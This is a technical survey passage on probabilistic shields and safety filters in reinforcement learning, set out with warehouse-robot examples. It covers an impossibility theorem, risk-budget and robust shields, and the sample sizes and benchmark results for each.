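|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | reckless | careful | 0.5 | yes |
| B | careful | reckless | 0.5 | yes |
| C | reckless | reckless | 1 | no |

Suppose that a shield leaves A and B alone because they are safe. When C arrives in aisle 1 and proposes to drive recklessly, its history and proposal are the same as A's, so the shield must allow the proposal. In aisle 2, C's history and proposal are the same as B's, so the shield must allow that proposal too. C therefore runs unchanged and always collides, so the shield isn't safe. Any shield that stops C has to interfere with A or B.

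The proof works for other bounds if the first step can also cause a collision. Let $x$ be the smaller of $\lambda/2$ and $(1-\lambda)/2$. On that step, the robot collides with probability $\lambda - x$, enters each aisle with probability $x$, and otherwise reaches the station. If the robot is reckless in one aisle, the total risk is exactly $\lambda$, and if it is reckless in both, the total is $\lambda + x$. For $\lambda = 0.02$, these totals are 0.02 and 0.03.

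C's danger is hard to assess because it lies partly in the aisle that C did not enter on this run. Working backwards from state to state fails in Misra and colleagues' counterexample for the same reason. A faster computer or a more accurate model wouldn't help, because the missing information is about what the agent does elsewhere.

### The optimistic and pessimistic shields

Since no shield can offer both guarantees, Heck and colleagues construct one shield for each. The optimistic shield treats the branches that the run did not take as if the agent would have acted as safely as possible in them. It adds up how much risk the agent's choices have added along the path so far and compares the sum with a budget:

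$$\sum_{k=0}^{t} \Pr(h_k)\,\bigl(p_{\min}(s_k,d_k) - p_{\min}(s_k)\bigr) \;\le\; \lambda - p_{\min}(s_I).$$

Here $d_k$ is the agent's choice at step $k$, $d_t$ is the choice it now proposes, and $\Pr(h_k)$ is the probability that a run with these choices matches this one up to step $k$. For a randomised choice, $p_{\min}(s_k,d_k)$ is the average over its actions. The sum is called the incurred risk. If it exceeds the budget, the shield restricts the agent to the safest actions.

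The pessimistic shield treats the other branches as if the agent would have acted as dangerously as possible. With $p_{\max}$ for the greatest probability of reaching $T$, it requires the agent to have earned enough safety:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{t} \Pr(h_k)\,\bigl(p_{\max}(s_k) - p_{\max}(s_k,d_k)\bigr) \;\ge\; p_{\max}(s_I) - \lambda.$$

In the two-doorway example with $\lambda = 0.2$, suppose an agent tosses a coin at the first doorway to decide whether to look. If it acts safely afterwards, its risk is $0.5\cdot 0.19 + 0.5\cdot 0.1 = 0.145$. The incurred risk is $0.145 - 0.1 = 0.045$, which is within the budget of $0.2 - 0.1 = 0.1$, so the optimistic shield allows the coin toss.

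For the pessimistic shield, the worst continuation after the coin toss has a risk of $0.5\cdot 0.271 + 0.5\cdot 0.19 = 0.2305$. The incurred safety is $0.271 - 0.2305 = 0.0405$, but the shield requires $0.271 - 0.2 = 0.071$, so it blocks the coin toss and makes the agent look. Looking raises the incurred safety to $0.271 - 0.19 = 0.081$, so the agent may take any action at the second doorway.

The same example shows how the optimistic shield can fail. Suppose that after the coin toss the agent always drives straight through the second doorway. If it looked at the first doorway, this adds $0.5\cdot 0.09 = 0.045$ to the incurred risk, for a sum of 0.09. If it drove through the first, this adds $0.45\cdot 0.09 = 0.0405$, for a sum of 0.0855. Both sums are within the budget of 0.1, so the optimistic shield never intervenes. The agent's actual risk is 0.2305, which exceeds the budget because the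 agent takes extra risk in both branches and the shield counts only one of them. In the two aisles, the optimistic shield lets agent C collide on every run.

The pessimistic shield, by contrast, is too strict. An agent that tosses a coin at the first doorway and always looks at the second has a total risk of 0.145. This behavior is safe, but the shield blocks the coin toss.

Heck and colleagues prove that the optimistic shield never interferes with a safe agent and that the pessimistic shield makes every agent safe. Both need little computation because they only keep a running total. On their benchmarks, however, the pessimistic shield was about as restrictive as a shield for $\lambda = 0$, and the optimistic shield had no advantage over a version of the δ-shield.

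### Building a shield from recorded choices

A more useful shield divides the allowance between the branches in advance. In the two aisles, it could allow recklessness in aisle 1 with probability at most $p$ and in aisle 2 with probability at most $1-p$. The total risk is then at most $0.5p + 0.5(1-p) = 0.5$ for any agent. Heck and colleagues call a safe shield saturated if it cannot allow any additional agent without becoming unsafe. Every $p$ from 0 to 1 gives a different saturated shield, and none allows everything that another does.

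They prove that a saturated shield always exists, though for models with loops the proof uses the axiom of choice and gives no method for finding one. In practice they approach a saturated shield step by step, starting from a shield that allows only the safest actions. A program goes through a log of an agent's proposals and the history that led to each. It adds a proposal to the allowed choices if no agent could then reach a risk above $\lambda$, and otherwise skips it.

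The order of the log affects which risks the program accepts. If recklessness in aisle 1 comes first, the program accepts it and later has to reject recklessness in aisle 2, so an early entry of little value can use up allowed risk that a better choice would have needed.

The shield just described is the offline version, since it needs the log beforehand. The online shield starts without a log. It records the agent's proposals during each episode and updates the allowed choices before the next episode, so it blocks a new risky choice the first time the agent proposes it but may allow it in later episodes.

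Updating the shield in the middle of an episode would be faster but unsafe. Suppose agent C is about to start and the shield doesn't yet allow recklessness anywhere. C then goes to aisle 1 or aisle 2 at random. In either case, an immediate update would allow recklessness in that aisle, since nothing else has used the allowance. Each updated shield is safe by itself, but C is reckless in whichever aisle it enters, so it always collides.

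### The shields compared

Heck and colleagues tested these shields on the greedy, timid and random agents whose risks without a shield showed the limits of a modified reward. All four models have a scheduler with zero risk from the start, and the original δ-shield allowed no risky choices in them at any value of $\delta$. They therefore introduced an additive version, which uses the difference between two risks instead of their ratio.

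Each entry in the table gives the probability of reaching a bad state and then the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed. The memoryless shield is a variant of the offline shield that ignores the history.

| Model and agent | $\lambda$ | Shield for $\lambda = 0$ | Additive δ-shield | Online | Offline | Memoryless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power management, greedy | 0.01 | 0; 77% | 0.479; 100% | 0.010; 79% | 0.010; 79% | 0.009; 79% |
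| Power management, greedy | 0.05 | 0; 77% | 0.479; 100% | 0.047; 84% | 0.050; 85% | 0.044; 84% |
| Power management, timid | 0.2 | 0; 98% | 0.063; 100% | 0; 98% | 0; 98% | 0.063; 100% |
| Slippery grid, greedy | 0.1 | 0; 2% | 0; 2% | 0.100; 20% | 0.100; 20% | 0; 2% |
| Drone, smaller grid, greedy | 0.2 | 0; 21% | 0.240; 100% | 0.160; 54% | 0.200; 66% | 0.054; 24% |
| Drone, larger grid, greedy | 0.2 | 0; 16% | 0.139; 92% | 0.197; 73% | 0.200; 74% | 0; 16% |

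The additive δ-shield was often either too permissive or too strict. In the power-management model, it left the greedy agent's behavior unchanged, at 48 times the risk permitted for $\lambda = 0.01$. In the slippery grid, it was as strict as the shield for $\lambda = 0$. It did best on the larger drone grid, where it stayed within the bound and was more permissive than any of the safe shields, but its construction did not guarantee that result.

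The online and offline shields always stayed within the bound, apart from sampling error in the online figures, which come from simulation. The amount they allowed beyond a shield for $\lambda = 0$ ranged from nothing in the third row to as much as 58 percentage points in the last. The online shield usually allowed nearly as much as the offline one, so a designer can do without a log. Memory was essential on the slippery grid and the larger drone grid but made no difference for the greedy agent in the power-management model.

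The timid agent in the third row has a risk of 0.063 without any shield, well below the limit of 0.2, yet the online and offline shields blocked 2% of its choices. The impossibility theorem shows that no safe shield can avoid such unnecessary blocking in every model. In this model, though, the memoryless shield blocked none of the timid agent's choices, so the theorem does not explain why the other two shields did.

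The online shield handled between about 700 and 1,800 queries per second on a single processor core, including simulation, compared with 2,200 to 2,900 for the shield for $\lambda = 0$. This is more than fast enough for a walking robot that chooses a movement 40 times a second. Much of the extra time is spent solving a small optimisation problem to check whether a randomised proposal is a mixture of choices that the shield already allows.

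The constructed shields needed more memory than the shield for $\lambda = 0$, which took at most about 10 MB. The online shield took up to 432 MB. It needed that much for the drone model with 1,859 states but only 99 MB for the one with about 87,000, because memory use depends on how many choices the program records and not directly on the size of the model. In most cases, the offline shield came close to its final permissiveness after about 40,000 construction steps.

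### A risk budget that the agent divides

A saturated shield divides the allowed probability of violation without regard to rewards. If it assigns the whole allowance to aisle 1 but haste increases the reward only in aisle 2, the agent loses the best safe behaviour. In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025) let the agent decide how to divide the allowance.

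They add a number $q$ to the state, a safety level that limits the probability of reaching $T$ from there. The robot starts with $q = \lambda$. At each step, the agent chooses its action, possibly at random, and also a new level $q_{s'}$ for every state $s'$ that may come next. The shield accepts the combination only if it meets two conditions:

$$\sum_a d(a) \sum_{s'} P(s,a)(s')\, q_{s'} \le q \qquad\text{and}\qquad q_{s'} \ge p_{\min}(s') \ \text{ for every } s',$$

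where $d(a)$ is the probability of choosing action $a$. The first condition prevents the average level from rising. The second ensures that the agent can keep the promise that each level represents, and it forces the level of a bad state to be 1. The probability of reaching $T$ therefore stays within $\lambda$, by the same argument as for trained certificates.

In the two-route warehouse with $\lambda = 0.02$, the agent can take the corridor with probability 0.4 and assign level 1 to the collision and level 0 to the station. The average level is $0.4\cdot 0.05\cdot 1 = 0.02$, so the shield accepts. The robot can therefore learn the mixture that takes 6.8 minutes, which it could not learn with fixed penalties or deterministic permissive schedulers.

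The program usually cannot compute $p_{\min}$ exactly, so it uses the upper bound from interval iteration, which never understates the risk.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that, with the exact values, the best scheduler for the enlarged model is also the best of all schedulers that meet the risk bound $\lambda$, including those with memory. With an upper bound on the values instead, the result approaches the optimum as that upper bound tightens, provided that some scheduler has a risk strictly below $\lambda$. An optimal safe scheduler is therefore available to the learner, but the learner may not find it, particularly because the enlarged model has a continuous range of levels to choose from.

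Their experiments used PPO on grid worlds, a data-streaming task and a Pac-Man maze with one ghost, with bounds from 0.001 to 0.05. The shielded learner met the bound throughout training. It also reached a reward at or near the maximum of 1 in the grid worlds, although it learned more slowly than PPO without a shield. The delay was longest where the agent had to cross a bridge over lava or go around it, since the shortest path was too risky. A Lagrangian method and CPO learned to satisfy the constraint, but neither optimised the reward in every task. In Pac-Man, the safety model had more than 100,000 states even without the coins.

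### Does the risk budget contradict the impossibility theorem?

The method is safe for every agent that uses it, and it can accommodate every safe scheduler. This does not contradict the theorem by Heck and colleagues, although it seems to at first, because the agent supplies more information than the theorem assumes.

In the two-aisle example, the agent starts with $q = 0.5$ and must assign a level to each aisle before chance picks one. Agent A assigns 1 to aisle 1 and 0 to aisle 2, and agent B does the reverse. Both assignments average 0.5, so the shield accepts them. Agent C would need a level of 1 in both aisles, which averages 1, so the shield rejects this at the start. The theorem's proof requires A and C to have identical histories when they reach aisle 1, but here their histories differ because A has already committed to driving carefully in aisle 2.

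Letting the agent divide the risk changes what counts as a shield. A shield as Heck and colleagues use the term needs only the run so far and the agent's next proposed action, and it works with an agent that somebody else trained. The risk-budget shield also needs the agent to specify how much risk it will take in branches that may never happen. Heck and colleagues therefore list the method among those that train policies to account for their own safety budget.

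A designer could still use the risk-budget shield with a finished scheduler by setting the levels to the scheduler's own probability of reaching $T$ from each state, which model checking can compute. But this requires full knowledge of the scheduler, and a designer with that knowledge can check directly whether the scheduler meets the bound. The impossibility theorem still applies to an agent that the designer can neither retrain nor inspect.

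### Risk budgets without a model

Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025), in *PROSH*, extend the risk budget to robots without a known model. Their algorithm, ProSh, limits the expected discounted cost and learns a neural-network estimate, called a critic, of the least cost that the robot can achieve after each action. If the agent's proposal would cost $t$ on average, the budget is $x$ and the safest action costs $q$, with $q \le x < t$, the shield replaces the proposal by the safest action with probability

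$$\frac{t-x}{t-q},$$

here without discounting. If the agent always proposes the corridor, with an expected 0.05 collisions and a budget of 0.02, this probability is 0.6, so the robot takes the corridor on 40% of trips.

The guarantee now depends on the critic. If its estimates are off by at most $\Delta$, the expected discounted cost stays within

$$x_0 + \frac{2\Delta}{1-\gamma},$$

where $x_0$ is the initial budget and $\gamma$ the discount factor for costs. At $\gamma = 0.99$, an error of 0.01 adds 2 to the limit. This may be tolerable if the limit is 10 units of cost. If the cost counts a collision that ends the run, the total can never exceed 1, so a limit of 2.02 guarantees nothing. To keep the addition below 0.005, the critic's largest error would have to be below 0.000025, and early in training nobody can expect such accuracy.

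ProSh also has a weaker claim to optimality, which the team proves only for deterministic environments. The agent sets a budget for each action, and a fixed formula passes it on to the next states, giving each one its own least cost plus the same surplus. In the two aisles, both have a least cost of 0, so each receives a budget of 0.5. The agent can be reckless half the time in either aisle, but it can't use the action's whole budget in aisle 1.

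Suppose that recklessness gains 10 points in aisle 1 and 2 points in aisle 2. The best safe agent is reckless only in aisle 1 and gains 5 points on average, while an agent using the equal division gains 3. If movement is deterministic, each action has only one next state, so there is nothing to divide. The team suggests learning a function to guide the division in random environments.

The tests of ProSh used six simulated tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard collection, with cost limits of 5 or 10. ProSh stayed within the limit throughout training on two running robots, and after a few steps on two tasks that involve driving in a circle. On the hardest tasks, which required reaching a goal between hazards, its average cost was below the limit, but the variation between runs extended above it. PPO-Saute, which adds the remaining budget to the state, stayed safe in these goal tasks but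 earned very little reward. On one of the running robots, it was safe and had the highest score.

### Shielding whole manoeuvres

A designer may know which single steps are dangerous without having a model of where they lead. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, start from such one-step rules and apply the shield to options. An option is a behaviour that lasts several steps, such as "drive north to the next intersection". A critic learns from experience how likely each option is to finish without a violation. For an option $o$ that takes action $a$ in state $s$ and arrives in $s'$, the estimate moves towards

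$$\text{safe}(s,a)\,\bigl(\beta(s') + (1-\beta(s'))\,\text{safe}(s',o)\bigr),$$

where $\text{safe}(s,a)$ comes from the one-step rules and $\beta(s')$ is the probability that the option ends in $s'$. The update resembles Q-learning's, except that it multiplies probabilities of safety where Q-learning adds costs.

The shield then multiplies the agent's probability of choosing each option by the option's estimated safety and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the agent is equally likely to choose either of two options, with safety 0.9 and 0.1. The shield changes the probabilities of choosing them to 0.9 and 0.1, which reduces the risk from 0.5 to 0.18.

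This calculation contains no $\lambda$. If both options have a safety of 0.1, the shield leaves the probabilities as they are and the risk stays at 0.9. The shield also has no effect on an agent that always picks the same option, such as a greedy scheduler from Q-learning, however dangerous that option is, as long as the option's estimated safety is above 0. Ascari and colleagues prove that the safety estimates have a unique correct value if every option ends within a fixed number of steps, but their theorem does not bound the total risk of a run.

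The method was tested in LogiCity, a simulated town, on a map of 43 by 43 cells with a military zone and, during school hours, pedestrians. With a critic that learned at the same time as the agent, the shield reduced violations by 87% compared with unshielded learning over the same options and by 83% compared with a Lagrangian method. A critic trained beforehand brought violations close to zero, but collecting the experience to train it may be dangerous on a real robot.

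On a smaller map, the agent was forced to repeat its previous movement with probability 0.3, so it could not always brake in time. The option shield allowed 75% fewer violations than a shield that checked one step at a time, or 98% fewer when its critic was trained beforehand. With both, the agent learned a nearly optimal route to the goal. The result supports looking beyond the next step, but the conditions were favourable because the designers supplied the options, the safety rules were correct, and the sensors made no errors.

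## Shields built from learned models

Most shields that keep the probability of a violation at or below $\lambda$ need exact transition probabilities. Nobody knows these for a real corridor, so the designer must estimate them from data, and the guarantee depends on the estimation error.

In the warehouse example, $\lambda = 0.02$ and the true collision probability in the corridor is 0.05. A shield that uses the true value can let the robot take the corridor on 40% of trips. If the designer instead uses an estimate of 0.02, based on records of 50 corridor trips with one collision, the shield allows the corridor on every trip and the robot collides on 5% of them. Such records are common, since 50 trips produce at most one collision with probability 0.28.

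More data makes the error smaller, but roughly half of all estimates are still too low. A learner rewarded for saving time uses the whole allowance, so any estimate below 0.05 leads it to break the bound.

### How much data, and from where

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent samples is likely to stray from its true value. To know the collision probability to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, it asks for

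$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2\cdot 0.01^2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n = 18{,}445$$

trips, about 922 of which would end in a collision. The inequality makes no use of the fact that collisions are rare. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which depends on the number of collisions actually seen, needs about a tenth of the data. With 100 collisions in 2,000 trips, it runs from about 0.04 to 0.06.

Simulated trips cause no damage, but an interval estimated from them covers the collision probability in the simulator, not in the real building. Logs of older robots or human drivers record trips in the real building, but they contain few examples of actions that people avoid. For an action with no recorded examples, the interval runs from 0 to 1, and the shield has to assume a collision probability of 1.

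The third source is the robot itself, starting with a safe scheduler. If the designer knows that the detour is safe but knows nothing about the corridor, the robot may still take the corridor on 2% of trips, because even if it collided there every time, its overall collision risk would stay within $\lambda = 0.02$. A thousand trips then yield 20 samples of the corridor and, on average, one collision. The robot can take the corridor more often as the upper limit on the collision risk there falls, provided the designer divides the 5% chance of error among all the times the program recomputes that limit.

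### Keeping a way back

Early work on safe exploration dealt with a robot that gathers its own data. Moldovan and Abbeel required the robot to be able to return home with a chosen probability, and they tested this rule on a simulated Mars rover. The terrain came from satellite measurements of a 2 km by 1 km area. The rover could descend slopes of 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so it could get stuck in a crater.

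An ordinary explorer soon got stuck in a crater and, over 15,000 steps, reduced the uncertainty about the terrain, measured as entropy, by 3,214. Requiring a return probability of 0.98 raised the reduction to 7,680, and requiring 0.70 raised it to 35,975. The safety rule therefore improved exploration here, but planning at the 0.98 level took about 6 seconds per step instead of 1.6.

The team also tried the same rule with average transition probabilities in place of the full range of possible terrains. This did as badly as unsafe exploration, even at 0.98. To see why, suppose a door on the robot's way home is either always locked or always open, with equal probability. The robot then has a probability of 0.5 of never getting home, however often it tries the door. Averaging gives each attempt a 0.5 chance of success, which makes a robot that keeps trying seem certain to get through.

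Another old precaution is to leave a safety margin. Moldovan and Abbeel describe a novice helicopter pilot who flies low enough to land safely if the engine is switched off, climbing higher only as skill improves. A statistical margin similarly sets the shield's estimate of danger higher than the data suggest, and the difference shrinks as samples accumulate.

### Robust MDPs

A robust MDP builds this margin into the model. It replaces each distribution $P(s,a)$ by a set $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ of distributions. An imaginary adversary picks one member of the set each time the robot acts, and its choice may depend on the whole run so far. A scheduler is safe if its probability of reaching $T$ is at most $\lambda$ whatever the adversary picks. The backward calculation of the least risk gains one step:

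$$x_s \leftarrow \min_a \max_{\mu\in\mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} \mu(s')\,x_{s'}.$$

If the sets are intervals, the inner maximum is easy to find. The program gives every next state its lowest allowed probability, then assigns the remaining probability to the most dangerous states first, up to their upper limits.

In the warehouse, the adversary always sets the collision probability to the upper limit of its confidence interval. For the following table, we assume that exactly 5% of the recorded corridor trips ended in a collision, and we use 95% Clopper–Pearson intervals and $\lambda = 0.02$.

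| Recorded corridor trips | Collisions among them | Upper limit | Corridor share allowed | Average travel time (minutes) | True collision probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0.249 | 8% | 9.4 | 0.004 |
| 200 | 10 | 0.090 | 22% | 8.2 | 0.011 |
| 2,000 | 100 | 0.0605 | 33% | 7.4 | 0.017 |
| 20,000 | 1,000 | 0.0531 | 38% | 7.0 | 0.019 |
| Exact model | – | 0.05 | 40% | 6.8 | 0.02 |

The robot stays within the bound in every row. Too little data costs it time.

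### Robust shielding

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) extends this from one corridor to whole models. Its program first samples every action in every state of the safety model and computes a Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability of each transition. If there are $\psi$ transitions and each interval misses the true value with probability at most $\tau$, all the intervals contain the true values at once with probability at least $1-\psi\tau$.

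The number of samples needed grows slowly with the number of transitions. A grid with 225 cells and five actions has up to 253,125 transitions if the designer doesn't know which moves are possible. For 95% confidence in all of them together, $\tau$, the error probability allowed for each transition, has to be about two in ten million. By Hoeffding's inequality, the sample size grows with the logarithm of $1/\tau$, so the same precision takes only 4.4 times as many samples of each action as a single 95% interval.

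Next, the program computes an upper bound on the least worst-case risk of each state. If this exceeds $\lambda$ at the start, no shield is possible yet and the designer needs more samples. Otherwise the program builds a risk-budget shield as for a known model, except that the budgets must hold for the worst distribution in each set:

$$\sum_a d(a)\max_{\mu\in\mathcal{P}(s,a)}\sum_{s'}\mu(s')\,q_{s'} \le q.$$

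As before, $d(a)$ is the probability of choosing action $a$, $q$ is the current budget, and $q_{s'}$ is the budget for the next state. For a temporal rule, the state also includes the automaton's mode.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every scheduler the shield accepts meets the bound in the real environment if the intervals contain the true probabilities. The program finishes computing the intervals before the learner starts, so the guarantee covers training from the first step.

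Conversely, they prove that with exact worst-case risks, the shield allows a scheduler whose return is at least as high as that of any scheduler that is safe for the whole robust MDP. If the safety model omits details that affect only the reward, this second result requires that a run in the safety model determine the full run. The Pac-Man example meets this condition because Pac-Man's route determines which coins remain.

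### The meaning of "with high confidence"

A confidence of 95% means that the procedure produces correct intervals at least 95% of the time, not that 95% of runs are safe. All runs share the same intervals, so if the intervals are wrong, the bound may fail on every run. With $\lambda = 0.001$, the overall probability of a violation on the robot's first run, including the chance that the data produced wrong intervals, is therefore only guaranteed to be at most $0.05 + 0.001 = 0.051$. The designer can shrink the dominant 0.05 term by collecting more samples. In the 225-cell grid, raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9999% takes only about 1.7 times as many.

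A thousand clean trips don't prove that a collision is impossible, so sampling alone can't support $\lambda = 0$ for an action that might lead to a bad state. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume either that the designer knows which transitions are possible or that every possible transition has a probability of at least $p_{\min}$, a known bound that the data cannot confirm. If $p_{\min}$ is 0.01, 368 clean corridor trips are enough to exclude a collision with 95% confidence, and if it is 0.001, it takes 3,688.

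### How return recovers with more samples

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested their shield in six simulated environments, with between 10 and 20,000 samples per action and state, and an overall confidence of 95%:

| Environment | States in the safety model | $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|
| Media streaming, limited use of the fast setting | 1,040 | 0.5 |
| Media streaming with a random danger level | 2,222 | 0.5 |
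| Grid with bombs, never touch one | 225 | 0.5 |
| Same grid, reach a medic within 10 steps of a bomb | 4,950 | 0.01 |
| Pac-Man, one ghost | 4,624 | 0.05 |
| Pac-Man, 10% of moves slip | 4,624 | 0.5 |

In one set of experiments, PPO agents trained with four different shields. One shield used the exact model, one used plain estimates, and two used intervals, one with knowledge of the possible transitions and one without. The plain-estimate shield often earned a high return but frequently missed the required safety at small and moderate sample sizes, for example in Pac-Man. Both interval shields met the requirement wherever the program could build them, but it could not build them in slippery Pac-Man with few samples. Their return started low and approached that of the exact-model shield as the number of samples increased.

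The safety figures are imprecise because each comes from only 45 evaluation episodes, 15 for each of three training runs. Even 45 episodes without a violation are compatible with a violation probability of 6%. The experiments can therefore reveal a badly unsafe shield, as they did with plain estimates, but the evidence for safety at $\lambda = 0.01$ comes from the proof.

Another theorem gives a loose bound on the lost return. Let $\eta$ be the most that the probability of any event can differ between a true distribution and a member of its set. Let $\kappa$ be the margin by which some scheduler satisfies the safety limit in the worst case. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\eta = 0.001$ and $\kappa = 0.1$, the bound allows a loss of about 79% of the largest possible difference in return. At $\eta = 0.0001$, this falls to about 28%. The losses in the experiments were much smaller at large sample sizes.

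These sample sizes suit simulators. At 20,000 samples each, the 225-cell grid needs 22.5 million moves, or 260 days at one move per second. The method also requires the program to be able to start from any state, which a real robot cannot do.

### Recovery-based shielding

A robot that learns while it operates has to build its shield from whatever it experiences. In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) propose a simpler shield for this situation. It enforces temporal rules through the usual product of states and automaton modes.

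The robot learns a task scheduler, which maximises reward, and a backup scheduler, which minimises the probability of ever breaking the rule. When the task scheduler proposes an action, the shield checks the risk of taking it once and following the backup from then on. If this risk is below an allowance $\lambda_t$ for step $t$, the robot takes the action. Otherwise the backup chooses the action. The allowances must add up to at most $\lambda$, so in an episode of 100 steps each could be $\lambda/100$.

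Goodall and Belardinelli state that this keeps the total risk within $\lambda$ if the backup alone would do so from the start, but that condition is slightly too weak. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.02 and each of two steps has an allowance of 0.01. The first step crosses a ramp with an unavoidable risk of 0.015, which exceeds the allowance, so the backup takes over and runs that risk. On the second step, the shield permits a shortcut with a risk of 0.009. The total risk is $0.015 + 0.985\cdot 0.009 \approx 0.024$, which exceeds $\lambda$. The proof omits the risk that the backup runs before the last permitted action. The bound holds if the backup's risk from the start plus all the allowances is at most $\lambda$.

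With known probabilities, a program can compute these risks before training. For unknown probabilities there are two versions.

**The version that estimates a model** counts how often each action led to each next state. It then computes the risk over a horizon of $H$ steps, on the assumption that any excessive risk shows up within $H$ steps. To allow for an error of $e$, it accepts an action only if the estimated risk is at most $\lambda_t - e$. The guarantee begins once the robot has tried every action in every state on the order of

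$$\Bigl(\frac{H}{e}\Bigr)^2 |S| \,\ln\frac{|A||S|}{\delta}$$

times, where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $\delta$ is the chance of a bad estimate. With 225 states, five actions, $H = 10$, $e = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula in the proof gives about 330 million visits to each pair. Far fewer may be enough in practice, because the formula allows for a jump from any cell to any other. But the theorem does not cover the period in which the robot collects these visits.

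**The version without a model** learns the risk directly, with an update similar to Q-learning's. For each number of steps $i$ already taken out of $H$, it keeps a table $R^{(i)}$ and moves each entry towards

$$\max\bigl\{C,\; R^{(i+1)}(s', a')\bigr\},$$

where $C$ is 1 if the step broke the rule and 0 otherwise, and $a'$ is the backup's action in the next state. The maximum makes the entry estimate the probability of at least one violation instead of the number of violations. The shield compares $R^{(0)}(s,a)$ with $\lambda_t$.

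Goodall and Belardinelli prove that these tables and the task scheduler converge with probability 1, but only in the limit. If the corridor's table entry starts at 0, the shield lets the robot through until it has collided, just as plain Q-learning would.

The proof also assumes that the robot tries every action in every state infinitely often. A working shield stops the robot from taking dangerous actions, so on a real robot this assumption conflicts with the purpose of the method.

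The next table compares the two versions with the version that uses exact probabilities and with unshielded Q-learning. Each entry gives the probability of a safe episode, then the return, averaged over the last 100 training episodes of ten runs.

| Environment | Required safety | Exact model | Estimated model | No model | Q-learning, no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 0.96 | 0.951; −21.4 | 0.985; −22.9 | 0.961; −21.7 | 0; −0.02 |
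| Bridge crossing | 0.95 | 1.000; 1.00 | 0.998; 1.00 | 0.998; 1.00 | 0.368; 0.30 |
| Grid with bombs, third rule | 0.99 | 0.997; 26.3 | 0.996; 23.2 | 0.979; 26.5 | 0; 32.7 |
| Small Pac-Man | 0.99 | 0.997; 0.995 | 0.984; 0.06 | 0.894; 0.91 | 0.396; 0.99 |

Both versions work well on the bridge. In Pac-Man, the version with an estimated model came close to meeting the safety requirement but got almost no return, while the version without a model kept most of the return but had over ten times the permitted rate of unsafe episodes. Across all nine environments in the paper, each version missed the requirement in four, in some cases by less than the reported error. The figures are from the end of training, so they leave out violations from earlier, when the estimates were still poor.

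For the good results with an exact model, Goodall and Belardinelli describe replacing the fixed allowances with a running budget, from which they subtract each step's immediate risk. This wastes less of the budget, but the allowances then add up to more than $\lambda$, a case their theorem as stated does not cover.

### Hidden states and changing probabilities

A shield requires the robot's current state as input. If the robot could be in either of two aisles, a shield for $\lambda = 0$ must allow only actions that are safe in both. Moldovan and Abbeel give an example in which a route home certainly exists through one of two places, but the robot cannot determine which. They classify entering that situation as unsafe.

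Goodall and Belardinelli note that earlier shields can guarantee safety under partial observation if the designer knows the structure of the transitions. Their extension learns everything from images. It uses DreamerV3, which trains a neural-network model of its environment, and estimates the risk of a proposed action from 512 imagined continuations. In the submarine game Seaquest, where the player had to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver, the shield reduced the violation rate from 0.00179 to 0.00025 without lowering the score. For a simulated car that had to avoid hazards, it reduced the rate from 0.084 to 0.004, but the return fell from 17.4 to 7.6. These reductions are useful, but safety is guaranteed only if the learned model is accurate enough, and the method does not establish that it is.

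A robust shield's bound survives any drift that stays inside the sets, because the adversary may pick a different member of the set at every step. More data narrows the sets, which makes the shield less tolerant of drift. Suppose busier traffic raises the corridor's collision probability from 0.05 to 0.06. The shield built from 2,000 trips allows the corridor on 33% of trips, so the risk rises to 0.0198, just within the limit. The shield built from 20,000 trips allows it on 38%, and the risk rises to 0.0226, which is over the limit. A designer who expects such changes has to widen the intervals or discard old data, and the Clopper–Pearson and Hoeffding methods give no guidance on how much.

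### Does a shield only move the trust to the model?

A shield built from a learned model partly shifts the designer's trust from the scheduler to the model. The guarantee assumes independent samples, stable probabilities and a state description that includes everything relevant to safety. If the data come from a simulator, all the doubts about the simulator remain.

The safety model is often much easier to check than the scheduler. In the Pac-Man test, the safety model has 4,624 states. Each state stands for up to $2^{28}$ arrangements of coins, and a scheduler may react differently to each arrangement.

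The intervals also limit how much a learner can exploit actions that look safe only by luck. If ten corridors have 20 recorded trips each, a shield based on plain estimates would put no limit on the use of any corridor without a recorded collision. Intervals that hold for all ten corridors at once, with 95% confidence, give such a corridor a collision probability of up to 0.26. With $\lambda = 0.02$, the robot may then use it on at most 8% of trips.

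For a single finished scheduler, direct testing usually needs less data than a shield. At $\lambda = 0.001$, testing takes 2,995 clean episodes regardless of model size, while a robust shield takes millions of samples even on a small grid. The extra data is justified when the scheduler is still changing, because the shield's intervals remain valid after each update, while the tests would have to be repeated.

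## Safety guarantees for continuous robot motion

A finite shield looks up the allowed actions for the robot's current state in a table. No table can list every state of a robot arm, a drone or a walking robot, because joint angles and speeds vary continuously. Dividing each variable's range into cells works for two or three variables, but, as with trained certificates, a six-joint arm would need far too many cells. Coarser cells make the shield too strict, because it must treat a whole cell as unsafe if the robot can't stop in even some of the cell's states.

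A finite shield can only replace a forbidden action with another one, but motor commands are continuous, so an unsafe command can often be made safe by reducing it slightly. Control engineers call a component that checks and corrects such commands a safety filter. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) reviews the main designs and shows that they are based on one principle.

### A region that the robot can always remain in

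In place of a list of safe states, a filter uses a region $\Omega$ with the following property: for every state $s$ in $\Omega$ there is an action $a$ such that

$$f(s,a,w) \in \Omega \quad\text{for every } w \in D.$$

Here $f$ gives the next state, $w$ is a disturbance such as wind, a worn motor or an error in the model, and $D$ is the range of disturbances the designer allows for. Control theorists call such a region robustly controlled-invariant. If the region contains no bad states, a robot that starts inside it can avoid failure forever.

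Such a region also leaves out doomed states, such as that of a drone flying at a wall too fast to turn away.

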